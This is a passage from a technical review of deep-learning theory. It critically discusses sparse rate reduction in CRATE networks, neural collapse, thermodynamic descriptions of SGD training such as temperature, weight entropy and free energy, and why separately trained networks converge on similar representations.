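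Neither set of curves shows whether a single trained attention step reduces R_c. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues measured the tokens at each layer against that layer's own subspaces, so both the tokens and the subspaces change from one layer to the next. Training does not hold the columns of U_k at a fixed length, so R_c could fall simply because U_k has smaller entries in a later layer. A fair test would compute R_c before and after the attention step with the same subspaces, as in the toy experiment, but in a trained network and with the tokens rescaled to the same size. Neither paper reports this comparison.

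### Does following the objective help?

Accuracy results only partly support the objective. Reversing the sign in CRATE-N improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.65 percentage points over CRATE-C, and Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that following the objective more faithfully helps. But CRATE-T reached 85.49%, compared with 81.52% for CRATE-N, with the same number of weights. Dropping the output matrix gave 83.18%, and using a fixed random matrix gave 80.73%. Almost any change to CRATE-C improved its accuracy, so the gain from reversing the sign need not come from better compression.

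Yu, Buchanan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the halves of a CRATE layer with their standard counterparts. They first trained the networks on the large ImageNet-21K collection. The original CRATE reached 74.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Standard attention alone raised this to 77.8%, a standard second half alone raised it to 79.2%, and a fully standard vision transformer reached 80.9%. The standard parts also contain more weights, which may account for some of the difference. However, the original CRATE's attention maps outlined objects better, with an overlap score of 23.9 in image segmentation, compared with 14.1 for the standard transformer.

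Hu and colleagues also asked whether the measure predicts how well a network generalises. They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of the four versions, two batch sizes, two learning rates, two widths and two levels of dropout, which randomly switches off features during training. Each run stopped when the training loss reached 0.01. They compared the measure, averaged over layers, with the generalisation gap (validation loss minus training loss).

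The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that two quantities rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Among the 32 networks with 384 features, the measure had a τ of 0.445, the highest of the 23 measures compared, which means it ranked about 72% of pairs correctly. The inverse of the margin, where the margin is the correct class's lead over the closest other class, came second at 0.415. The measure ranked about seven more of the 496 pairs correctly than the inverse margin did.

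With 768 features, the measure again came first, with a correlation of 0.407. Flatness, which describes how much random change the weights tolerate, came second at 0.337. But flatness did better (0.409 against 0.313) when Hu and colleagues varied one training setting at a time and averaged the correlations. At the smaller width, much of the measure's advantage came from comparisons among the four versions of CRATE, where its correlation was 0.714, while its correlation for changes in batch size was slightly negative.

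These correlations make the measure a promising predictor within the CRATE family. They do not show that a lower value causes better generalisation, although Hu and colleagues sometimes use causal language. The four versions also differ in other ways, any of which could affect the gap.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that directly changed the measure's value. Hu and colleagues added the measure to the training loss for a single layer, usually the last. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 76.87% to 77.61% in CRATE-C, but only from 86.67% to 86.79% in CRATE and from 85.49% to 85.52% in CRATE-T. The last two gains amount to only 12 and 3 of the 10,000 test pictures, and Hu and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varied between runs, so the gains in the more accurate versions may be due to chance. Applying the penalty to a randomly chosen layer at each step lowered accuracy in all four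 versions.

### Ordinary transformers

Hu and colleagues limit their conclusion to the CRATE family because sparse rate reduction is not properly defined for a standard transformer. R_c requires a set of subspaces, and in CRATE each attention head provides one through its single matrix U_k. A standard head has separate matrices for queries, keys and values, and the theory does not determine which should count as the subspace.

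The choice of matrix matters because rescaling the weights in standard attention can hide or create changes in the rate. Doubling a head's queries and halving its keys leaves every attention score unchanged, so the network computes the same function. But this raises a rate measured with the query matrix by up to one bit for each dimension of the head, and lowers a rate measured with the key matrix. Two networks that behave identically on every input can therefore have different values of R_c.

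The count of non-zero features has a similar problem. CRATE's layers end in a ReLU, which produces exact zeros. A standard transformer layer instead adds its result to the old features, so hardly any entry is exactly zero. A researcher can count small entries instead, but the count then depends on the threshold.

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues measured compression and sparsity in standard vision transformers, using sparsity thresholds of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and found that these networks do not optimise sparse rate reduction from layer to layer. They present the result as a contrast that favours CRATE, but it also counts against the broader claim, proposed in the paper's conclusion, that large models such as GPT-4 are unlikely to do anything beyond compressing data and interpolating. If standard transformers do not lower the paper's measure of compression, the derivation of CRATE cannot support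 that claim about them, though they may still compress in some other sense.

The total rate R can be computed for any network without specifying any subspaces, and so can ΔR when labels divide the features into groups. For image classifiers, we can therefore compare rate reduction directly with the best-known description of what ordinary training produces.

### Neural collapse

Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse in 2020. When a classifier keeps training after it fits its training pictures, the features just before the final layer tend towards an arrangement in which all the pictures of a class lie at one point, the class average. These points are equally far from the average of all the classes and, measured from there, as widely separated as possible. Two classes lie in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle, and with k classes the cosine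 of the angle between any two is −1/(k − 1).

The MCR² objective instead favors classes that lie at right angles to each other and each spread over several dimensions. For this reason, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues describe their approach as "at odds with neural collapse". They add that neural collapse usually concerns one feature vector for a whole image, whereas CRATE represents an image with many tokens.

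The disagreement is greatest with two classes. Neural collapse puts them at opposite points, z and −z, where ΔR is zero, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs. The coding rate uses only products of features with each other, so the minus signs cancel: (−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ.

The disagreement about angles shrinks as the number of classes grows. The next table gives ΔR in bits for equal classes that have each collapsed to one point, with 128 features, vectors of length one and ε² = 0.5.

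| Number of classes | Angle under neural collapse | ΔR at that angle | ΔR at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 120° | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 96.4° | 18.0 | 19.7 |

For ten classes, neural collapse achieves over 90% of the rate reduction (ΔR) that perpendicular points would. Variety within each class matters far more, since ΔR rises from 19.7 to 72.0 bits if each class spreads evenly over 12 perpendicular dimensions instead of one.

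These figures assume that the features have an average of zero. Neural collapse describes positions relative to the common average, but the coding rate measures spread from the origin, so subtracting the average (centring) can change ΔR greatly. In the earlier example, with cats at (1, 0) and dogs at (0, 1), ΔR was 0.42 bits. Subtracting the average, (½, ½), moves them to (½, −½) and (−½, ½), directly opposite each other across the origin, and ΔR falls to zero. A linear classifier with an adjustable threshold separates the classes equally well before and after centring.

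ReLU features cannot be negative, so the angle between two of them is at most 90°. Collapsed classes at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), partly fit both theories. They have the shape that neural collapse predicts after centring and the angles that MCR² favours before centring. But features of (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) also point in opposite directions after centring. Before centring, they are only six degrees apart, so ΔR is close to zero. Neural collapse in a ReLU network therefore doesn't determine its ΔR. A reported ΔR is meaningful only if the researcher states whether the features were centred.

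The number of dimensions per class distinguishes the theories better, and in ordinary classifiers the available evidence favours neural collapse. When Yu, Chan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, only about one dimension per class remained. Collapse also appears to develop gradually with depth. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues cite work by Hangfeng He and Weijie Su, who found that classes separate progressively from shallow to deep layers.

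An ordinary classifier can thus lower the coding rate of each class from layer to layer without approaching the arrangement that maximizes the MCR² objective. A falling class rate is consistent with both MCR² and neural collapse, so the total rate R is more useful for distinguishing them. R should stay high under MCR², because each class keeps its variety, but fall under neural collapse as the classes shrink to a few points.

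### Language models

Neither picture transfers easily to language. If each possible next token is a class, there are far more classes than features. The text model CRATE-BERT-Base, for instance, has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens but only 768 features, so at most 768 classes can be perpendicular and at most 769 can form the arrangement of neural collapse. The same passage can also continue in many ways, so its features have no single class point to converge on. Researchers have instead estimated how many bits the features carry at different depths.

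*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the coding rate at each layer of Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about one billion weights. It used 262,144 sentences from the Pile, a large text collection, and took the feature vectors at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. For each layer and position, it trained a separate small network to encode the vectors as strings of zeros and ones, and used the entropy of these strings as the estimate.

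The entropy was higher in deeper layers. Within each layer, it rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which took more tokens in deeper layers. The paper concludes that each layer adds information about the context to the token's vector, up to a fixed capacity.

This is the opposite of a steady fall in bits, but the model could still be compressing its input. Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on the token and perhaps its position. Attention then adds information from earlier tokens, so the vector at one position can carry more bits even while the vectors of the whole text together lose some. CRATE's R_c is computed over all the tokens of one input, while the entropy in Llama is computed at one position across many texts, so the two can move in opposite directions.

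*Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) studies a language model split between two machines, where the first computes the early layers and sends compressed features to the second. The rate is the number of bits per token, and the distortion is the loss of quality in the final predictions. Across three evenly spaced split points in GPT-2 Small, two of the compression methods had a worse trade-off between rate and distortion the later the split came, which means that deeper features were harder for these methods to compress without harming the predictions.

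The result depends on how well the compression method suits the features. The paper compared three methods at the sixth layer, and the two more complex ones needed about 20% and 89% more bits than the simplest for the same quality. A method that fits the features of later layers poorly would make them look less compressible than they are. Each figure is the number of bits one particular method used, which may be well above the minimum possible.

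Conklin and colleagues report compression in language models, but they measure it over the course of training and average it across layers. A model can compress in this sense, grouping its features more tightly as pretraining continues, while each token's vector still gains information from layer to layer. The results from Llama and GPT-2 do not support the idea that a language model needs fewer bits per token at each successive layer. Testing rate reduction itself would require computing the coding rate of all the tokens in a text at every layer, with the same ε and feature length.

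## What are the temperature and entropy of a training run?

Thermodynamic theories assign a training run an effective temperature, which measures how strongly the weights fluctuate as SGD moves from one random batch to the next.

The oldest candidate for this temperature is the learning rate η divided by the batch size b. Averaging over b examples divides the variance of the gradient estimate by b, and multiplying the estimate by η multiplies its variance by η². Each step therefore adds variance proportional to η²/b. The number of steps needed to make the same progress downhill is proportional to 1/η, so the total variance added is proportional to η/b.

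Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, built a free energy on this ratio. They treated SGD as continuous random motion and assumed that the distribution of the weights eventually stops changing. With one further assumption about the forces on the weights, they proved that the final distribution minimises

E[Φ] − (η/2b) H,

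where H is the weight entropy and Φ is an energy that depends on the network and the data, but not on η or b. To keep the effect of the entropy term constant, one should raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, and Chaudhari and Soatto cite experiments by others in which this rule worked well.

The formula has the form U − TS, but Φ is generally not the training loss. A calculation with a single weight helps show when Φ and the loss agree.

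### One weight in a valley

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, start from a loss of ½ax², where x is the weight's distance from the bottom of a valley and a is the curvature. The gradient is ax, and the batch estimate adds random noise with variance σ². One step of SGD changes x to

(1 − ηa)x − η · noise.

The step multiplies the existing variance of x by (1 − ηa)² and adds η²σ². Once the jitter has settled, its variance v is the same before and after a step, so

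v = (1 − ηa)²v + η²σ², which gives v = ησ²/(a(2 − ηa)).

(One equation in the paper's text omits the factor η² from the noise, but the final formula is correct.) The average excess loss is ½av. If ηa is much smaller than 2, this is simply

ησ²/4,

whatever the curvature. In a steeper valley the weight stays closer to the bottom, but the same distance costs more, and the two effects cancel. The table shows the exact values for η = 0.1 and σ² = 4, where the formula gives an excess of 0.1.

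| Curvature a | Variance of the weight | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.01 | 0.1005 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

In the last row ηa is 1, too large for the approximation. At a = 20 the jitter would grow without limit.

Physicists call this cancellation equipartition. In equilibrium, every direction in which the energy is quadratic has an average energy of ½T, regardless of its stiffness. Setting ½T equal to ησ²/4 gives T = ησ²/2. Since σ² is the variance of a batch estimate, it is proportional to 1/b, so the temperature is again proportional to η/b.

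The calculation also shows that the jitter takes roughly 1/(ηa) steps to reach equilibrium. With η = 0.1, that is 100 steps for a = 0.1 but 100,000 steps for a = 0.0001, so nearly flat directions may never reach equilibrium during a training run.

### When the noise is uneven

Suppose a network has two weights, with noise variances of 1 and 3. The same formula gives them temperatures of η/2 and 3η/2, so no single temperature describes both. This is why Φ can differ from the loss. Chaudhari and Soatto proved that Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the weights.

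In practice, they found that the noise in small image networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 occupied only 0.3% to 2% of the possible directions. Some unevenness in the noise is inevitable in large networks, because N training examples cannot produce noise in more than N directions, and such networks often have more weights than examples.

Uneven noise can also keep the weights circulating. Steadily stirred tea may look the same from minute to minute, but it isn't in equilibrium, because it keeps flowing around the cup. Chaudhari and Soatto showed that, under their assumptions, SGD has a similar circulating motion, which leaves the free energy unchanged. To look for it, they trained a small network on shrunken MNIST digits for 100,000 epochs, almost all at a fixed learning rate. The weight changes had slow rhythms, and the weights stayed correlated over long periods, which simple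 jitter around a minimum would not produce. But a slow drift along nearly flat directions might produce similar patterns, so the experiment is better evidence against simple jitter than for circulation.

Researchers still use the ratio η/b despite these problems. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025), for example, classifies networks in training as non-equilibrium systems but uses the ratio to measure how much their weights fluctuate.

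### Measuring temperature from loss and entropy

Sadrtdinov and colleagues hypothesise that SGD at a fixed learning rate η minimises U − TS, where U is the average training loss, S is the weight entropy and the temperature T is an increasing function of η. They didn't choose a formula for T in advance. They measured U and S at many learning rates and tested whether such a function exists.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer convolutional network. They used an 8-channel version, which was too small to fit every training image, and a 64-channel version, which was large enough. Normalisation layers made the output depend only on the direction of the weight vector, but the vector's length would still have affected how far each step turned it, so they rescaled it to length one after every step. They tried 28 learning rates between 0.00001 and 1,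 with batches of 128 images and 1.6 million steps per run.

They took 1,000 weight vectors from a stretch of the run, linked each to its 50 nearest neighbours and estimated the entropy from the total length of the links. For a network with D weights, doubling all the distances raises both this estimate and the true entropy by D ln 2. The estimate leaves out an unknown constant, but this doesn't affect the temperature, which depends only on differences in entropy.

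The estimate has other weaknesses. A thousand points give little information about a distribution in thousands of dimensions, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be biased. All the points also come from one stretch of one run. A higher learning rate means longer steps, which tend to spread the points out even if the run has covered only a small part of the distribution.

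In the small network, loss and entropy rose with the learning rate. The temperature, calculated as the slope dU/dS, also rose smoothly. The pattern was the same for ResNet-18 and on CIFAR-100. Sadrtdinov and colleagues left out the lowest learning rates, at which training had not settled, and the highest, at which the weights moved almost at random over the whole sphere. This left 18 of the 28 rates for the small convolutional network and 11 for the large one.

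At low learning rates, however, the large network's loss and entropy kept falling instead of settling, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues calculated dU/dS from the changes during a single run. This ratio declined steadily towards zero. At T = 0, the free energy equals the loss, and SGD can settle at a minimum.

They illustrate the difference with a toy loss on a sphere. Each training example has a great circle on which its loss is zero. Any two of these circles cross, and both gradients are zero where they do, so SGD can stop there. Three circles generally have no point in common, so wherever the weights are, at least one example's gradient moves them.

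The large network only partly matched this account. If a network can fit every example exactly, the gradients of single batches should shrink as fast as the full gradient as training approaches the minimum. But when the full gradient shrank tenfold, the batch gradients shrank only about sixfold. With fewer training images, the two rates were closer. Sadrtdinov and colleagues write that it would take an impractical number of steps to find out whether the noise in the full experiment would eventually vanish or level off. A temperature of exactly zero is therefore an extrapolation.

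### What could have gone wrong in the test?

Sadrtdinov and colleagues define T as dU/dS, so the free energy has zero slope at that learning rate by construction. The point could be a maximum or a minimum, depending on the shape of the curve.

Suppose three learning rates give entropies of 0, 1 and 2. If the losses are 0, 0.5 and 1.5, the middle learning rate has the lowest U − TS when T is between 0.5 and 1. If the losses are 0, 1 and 1.5, the middle learning rate doesn't have the lowest U − TS at any T. The hypothesis therefore requires the loss to rise more and more steeply as the entropy rises, which is equivalent to T rising with the learning rate. The experiments could have contradicted this, but they did not over the learning rates included.

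However, this test is easy to pass. Near the bottom of a quadratic valley, the excess loss is proportional to η, while the entropy grows only with the logarithm of η, so the slope dU/dS is proportional to η even if the noise is uneven. In the example with noise variances of 1 and 3, the measured temperature is exactly η, and at that temperature SGD's learning rate gives a lower free energy than any other learning rate.

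Yet SGD does not minimise the free energy in this example. If the two weights shared the excess loss equally, the total loss would be the same, but the entropy would be higher by ½ ln(4/3) (about 0.14) and the free energy lower. The test does not detect this because it compares only distributions that SGD produces at different learning rates, whereas in physics the Boltzmann distribution has the lowest free energy of all distributions. The experiments show that loss and weight entropy rise together in an orderly way, but not that SGD reaches thermal equilibrium with the loss as its energy.

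### Weight decay as pressure

*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (November 2025) calculates the temperature from the training settings and the measured gradient noise instead of fitting it to the results. It also lets the length r of the weight vector change under weight decay of strength λ.

If a network's output depends only on the direction of its weight vector, the gradient is always at right angles to that vector. Each gradient step then makes the vector slightly longer, like moving along a tangent to a circle, and weight decay makes it shorter. Let d be the number of weights and σ² the noise variance in each direction when the vector has length one. A step adds about η²σ²(d − 1)/r² to the squared length, and weight decay removes 2ηλr². The two balance when

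r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2λ).

The temperature is ησ²/(2r²). With λ as the pressure p and r²/2 as the volume V, the balance becomes

pV = ½(d − 1)T,

which is the ideal gas law with ½(d − 1) in place of the gas constant. In a narrow ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the length of the weight vector matched the formula closely, except when learning rate and weight decay were both large. The paper treats this as a sanity check, because the formula follows from the equations of motion without any thermodynamics.

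The paper gives more weight to a Maxwell relation for the weight entropy:

∂S/∂ln η − ∂S/∂ln λ = ½(d − 1).

The network had 43,692 weights. After the entropy estimates were smoothed, the two sides agreed to within about 3%. The paper presents such tests as strong evidence for the thermodynamic account because the relations being tested do not follow directly from its equations of motion.

But this relation also follows from the networks' insensitivity to the length of the weight vector, which means that doubling all the weights halves the gradient. If the starting weights are doubled, the learning rate is multiplied by 4 and the weight decay is divided by 4, every step keeps its direction and doubles in length. The run is then a copy of the original at twice the scale. The settled weight entropy rises by (d − 1) ln 2, which is what the Maxwell relation predicts for these changes. This argument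 uses no temperature or free energy, and it holds for any kind of gradient noise. The 3% agreement therefore doesn't favour thermodynamics over any other account of these networks.

The theory passed more demanding tests in a simulation with only three weights and artificially even noise. In one, the free energy was at or very near its minimum at the settings actually used. The paper could not repeat this test on real networks, because their energy is the unknown Φ. The theory also assumes that the noise has constant strength, but in ResNet-18 its strength varied with the settings. At a weight decay of 0.1, the calculated temperature even fell as the learning rate rose from 0.1 to about 0.3.

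### A test on a language model

Liu and colleagues applied the valley calculation to language models. Following earlier work, they assume that a language model's loss resembles a river valley, with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. The weights bounce quickly between the sides while drifting slowly downstream. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduces the bouncing, so the final loss should fall in proportion to the final learning rate.

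They trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, on web text for 10,000 steps. After a warm-up of 2,000 steps, the learning rate stayed at 0.0006 for 7,000 steps and then fell over the last 1,000 to a final value η, which differed from run to run. Except at very low final rates, the loss on held-out text was

3.145 + 110η.

At η = 0.0006, with no reduction at the end, the excess is 0.066, or about 2% of the total loss.

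The model was trained with Adam, a common variant of SGD that adapts the step for each weight, so ησ²/4 doesn't strictly apply. Liu and colleagues instead used the formula for a simplified version of Adam that moves every weight by η in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. This gives an excess loss of about 0.31ση in each steep direction, which, like ησ²/4, is proportional to η and independent of curvature.

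The test supports the straight line more than the formula behind it, because Liu and colleagues did not predict the slope. They estimated σ at 0.00007, so a slope of 110 requires about 5 million steep directions, or 4% of the weights. They consider this reasonable because most directions in a large network are flat. Counting the steep directions separately would make the test much stronger. The SGD formula would require about 90 billion steep directions, over 700 times as many as the model has weights, so it cannot explain the slope.

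The straight line no longer fit at very low final learning rates. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and rose below that. Liu and colleagues attribute this to cooling too quickly, as when silica sets as glass instead of quartz. The jitter takes about 1/(ηa) steps to settle, so it settles more slowly as the learning rate η falls. Consistent with this explanation, they found that incomplete cooling added little to the loss when the final phase lasted at least 3,000 steps.

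The valley model also suggests how to lower the learning rate. If the jitter has settled at a rate η and the next step uses a lower rate η′, the excess loss falls by an amount proportional to η′(η − η′). A very small η′ hardly moves the weights, while an η′ close to η adds almost as much jitter as it removes. The best choice is η/2, so the ideal schedule starts with a sudden halving. It then continues as

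(η/2)/(1 + t/t₀), with t₀ = 2/(aη),

where t is the number of steps since the halving. In a simulation of 10,000 valleys with equal curvature, this schedule gave the lowest loss of those tried. When the curvatures differed, the flatter valleys needed slower cooling, so no single schedule of this kind was best for all of them. Real networks have many different curvatures, which limits the use of the exact formula.

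Entropy has its clearest role in a valley whose width changes along its floor. Jitter pushes the weights towards the wider stretches, where the weight entropy S is higher, even though it adds the same average loss, ησ²/4, in narrow and wide stretches. The strength of this push is T times the rate at which the entropy rises along the floor. For slow movement along the floor, SGD therefore behaves as if it were minimising a free energy, the height of the floor minus TS.

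Liu and colleagues looked for this force in GPT-2 by comparing runs with main learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, all ending at 0.0006. If the force were absent, runs whose learning rates add up to the same total should travel equally far downstream and reach the same loss. The losses were close, but slightly better at the lower rates. Liu and colleagues infer that the valley narrows slightly downstream, so that entropy holds the weights back a little, but other effects of long steps could also explain such a small gap. Their runs were short, and they note that the force might be stronger later in training. They leave tests on larger models to future work.

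### More than one temperature and entropy

Different thermometers give the same reading in a physical system at equilibrium, but a training run has at least three definitions of temperature. Chaudhari and Soatto use the learning rate and batch size, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues use the slope of loss against entropy. In 2021, Fioresi and co-workers proposed a definition based on how much the weights move, by analogy with the kinetic energy of molecules. According to *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, Fioresi's group calculated a temperature for each layer and found that it depended on the training settings in a more complicated way than the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/b.

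Measuring all three in the same run would directly test whether the run is at equilibrium. If they differed by more than a constant factor, or if the layers had different temperatures, a single T would only summarize the noise. It could still help an engineer choose a learning rate, but equilibrium results from physics would not automatically apply.

Entropy also has more than one meaning here. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) calculates the total entropy that noisy training produces, which includes the change in weight entropy and the entropy released to the surroundings as heat. When the noise becomes very weak, the weight entropy's contribution to the scaled total vanishes. The remaining term is proportional to the learning rate times the squared gradient, and is closely related to the gradient-fluctuation term that Ziyin and colleagues call entropy.

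### From weights to representations

None of these SGD experiments measured the features. Chaudhari and Soatto still state that their free energy is equivalent to the information bottleneck, and that SGD therefore "naturally" acquires the properties of bottleneck features. Their argument has the same gap as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's, because widely spread weights need not produce features that discard information.

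Weight entropy can change without any change in what the network represents. The enlarged copy of a training run has 4 times the learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay, which doubles the length of the weight vector. In the narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, this raises the weight entropy by about 30,000 nats, but the enlarged network still gives exactly the same output for every picture at every step.

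Temperature may still influence features indirectly, by making training more likely to reach some solutions than others. Sadrtdinov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a high learning rate at the start of training favoured features that occupy fewer dimensions. To test this, one could train copies of a network at different temperatures, cool them until they reach the same loss, and compare the coding rates of their features at the same scale and precision. If the rates differed consistently, temperature would help to predict both how well a network fits its data and how it compresses them.

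For GPT-2, lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduced the loss by several hundredths. The reduction could come from less noise in the weights, better features or both. The same measurement would help to separate these possibilities by comparing the features on the same text just before and just after cooling.

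## Why would separately trained networks arrive at the same representation?

Ziyin and colleagues argue that training noise selects among equally good solutions. They argue that this is why networks often end up with similar features even when they start from different random weights and, in some cases, learn from different kinds of data.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that this similarity increases as models improve, and that networks with different objectives, training data and types of input converge towards a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, a photograph and a caption of the same scene are two shadows of one object.

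### Evidence of convergence

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and look at how the feature vectors of different inputs relate to each other within each network. Comparing the networks feature by feature doesn't work, because one network's features may be a rotated copy of the other's, and the two may have different numbers of features. Each network's kernel is the table of inner products between all pairs of its feature vectors, and it determines every distance and angle between them. For a given number of features and precision, it also determines the coding rate R.

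Huh and colleagues mostly used a simpler score, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, they found the k closest other inputs in each network and calculated the share of these neighbours that the two networks had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other more than those that performed badly.

They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. More detailed captions also increased agreement. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

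They suggest three causes of convergence:

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general models have less choice.
- **Capacity.** If a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to be able to reach it.
- **Simplicity.** Deep networks favour simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every picture, and every caption, corresponds to exactly one event. A contrastive network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from randomly paired ones. Under suitable conditions, the inner product of two feature vectors becomes, up to a constant, the logarithm of a ratio. This ratio is how often the two observations occur together divided by how often they would by chance. For example, two events that each occur 10% of the time would coincide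 1% of the time by chance, so if they coincide 5% of the time, their ratio is 5. The ratio is the same whether the events are observed as pictures or as captions, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on captions learn the same kernel.

Real captions and pictures are not interchangeable. Huh and colleagues point out that language may not convey what it is like to watch a solar eclipse, and a picture can hardly express a belief in free speech. They also expect their argument to fail for specialised systems, which can rely on shortcuts that suit a single task.

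### A penalty that comes from finite steps

Ziyin and colleagues propose a fourth cause, which depends on the difference between reducing the loss in discrete steps and reducing it continuously.

For a loss of ½x², the gradient is x. With a learning rate η of 0.1, one step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.9. Following the gradient continuously for the same length of time moves x slightly less, multiplying it by 0.905, because the gradient shrinks along the way. Adding η/4 times the squared gradient to the loss almost removes this difference. It makes the gradient 5% larger, so following it continuously multiplies x by 0.9003.

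For SGD, averaging the correction over batches gives a new total,

F = loss + γ‖θ‖² + (η/4) · (mean squared batch gradient),

where θ stands for all the weights and γ is the strength of weight decay. The formula is accurate to first order in the learning rate. Training with finite, noisy steps thus behaves roughly like smooth descent on F.

The mean squared batch gradient has two parts, the square of the average gradient and the variance between batches. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero but the variance usually isn't. The extra term can therefore favour one solution over another when both have the same loss. Ziyin and colleagues call this effect an entropic force, by analogy with forces in physics that energy alone cannot explain. A stretched rubber band, for example, pulls back mainly because its molecules have more possible arrangements when it is short.

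Training lowers this "entropy", whereas a free energy U − TS favours high weight entropy, so "gradient-fluctuation term" is a clearer name.

### Two weights with a fixed product

The smallest example is a network with two weights that computes w₂w₁x. Suppose the labels are y = x + ε, where ε is noise independent of x. The network fits best when w₁w₂ = 1, but infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this.

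At any such pair, the gradient of the squared error on one example is −2εxw₂ for the first weight and −2εxw₁ for the second. The gradient-fluctuation term is therefore proportional to w₁² + w₂². This sum is 2 for the pair (1, 1) and 4.25 for (2, ½), so the entropic force favours (1, 1).

With label noise, gradient steps shrink the difference w₁² − w₂². Let g be the slope of the batch loss with respect to the product w₁w₂. One step changes w₁ to w₁ − ηgw₂ and w₂ to w₂ − ηgw₁, which multiplies the difference by exactly 1 − η²g². With η = 0.1 and an average g² of 1, the difference shrinks by about 1% per step. Starting from (2, ½), it falls from 3.75 to below 0.04 in about 460 steps. Smooth descent would leave the difference unchanged. Without label noise, g would be zero at every pair of weights that fits the data, and the weights would stay at the first such pair they reached.

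Weight entropy would not select (1, 1) in this example. The valley is steeper at (2, ½), but the noise there is stronger by the same factor, so the weights jitter equally far across the valley at both points.

Weight decay also penalises w₁² + w₂², so it leads to the same pair of weights as the entropic force. The two effects differ only when matrices replace the single weights.

### Balance between layers

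At (2, ½), the mean squared gradient of the second weight is 16 times that of the first. At (1, 1) they are equal. Ziyin and colleagues prove a general version for networks with ReLU layers. At any local minimum of F, every two layers i and j satisfy

η(Gᵢ − Gⱼ) = 4γ(‖Wᵢ‖² − ‖Wⱼ‖²),

where Gᵢ is the mean squared batch gradient of layer i and ‖Wᵢ‖² is the sum of its squared weights.

The proof uses the fact that multiplying one layer by a positive factor and dividing another by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. This rescaling changes the other two terms of F, and at a minimum of F those changes must cancel. The layers end up with equal gradients if there is no weight decay, and with equal weights if weight decay acts alone. In ordinary training both terms act, and the result lies in between.

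Ziyin and colleagues compare gradient balance to equipartition in physics, treating a layer's mean squared gradient as its temperature. In small networks trained on noisy labels from another network, the layers became more balanced as the gradient-fluctuation term fell, but the loss showed no such relationship with balance.

They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 after 100 epochs. The squared gradients then increased, as the theory predicts, because a lower learning rate weakens the penalty on them. They write that only the entropic loss can explain this, but weight decay could also explain it. In networks with normalisation layers, a lower learning rate combined with weight decay also shortens the weight vector, which makes the gradients larger. Repeating the experiment with the length of the weight vector held fixed would separate the two explanations.

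### A proof for linear networks

The theory's strongest result about features concerns deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several trainable matrices in turn, with no nonlinear function such as ReLU between them. Ziyin and colleagues place fixed invertible matrices before and after the trainable ones as a simple model of the rest of a larger network. A second network may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices. Another invertible matrix may also mix its inputs first, to represent a different view of the same data.

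Their theorem states that every hidden layer of one network has the same features as every hidden layer of the other, apart from a rotation and a scale factor. It requires the following:

- Training uses no weight decay.
- The learning rate approaches zero but never equals it, so the gradient-fluctuation term only decides between solutions with the same loss.
- The labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise that is independent of the inputs.
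- The layers are wide enough to represent that function.
- Both networks reach a global minimum of F.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain why this is surprising. If you multiply the output of any hidden layer by an invertible matrix and let the next layer undo it, the network still computes the same function, but its hidden features are stretched or skewed. Almost all solutions with the lowest loss are therefore not aligned. The gradient-fluctuation term rules out all of these changes except rotations, which don't affect distances or angles.

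A small example shows how this works and why weight decay gives a different result. Two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each have variance 1, and the labels are x₁ and x₂ with equal amounts of noise added. Two networks, each with two layers, receive different versions of the inputs: network A receives (x₁, x₂) and network B receives (x₁, 10x₂). The table gives the hidden features that each penalty produces, up to rotation.

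| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-fluctuation term | (x₁, x₂) | 2.67 × (x₁, x₂) |
| Weight decay | (x₁, x₂) | (x₁, 3.16x₂) |

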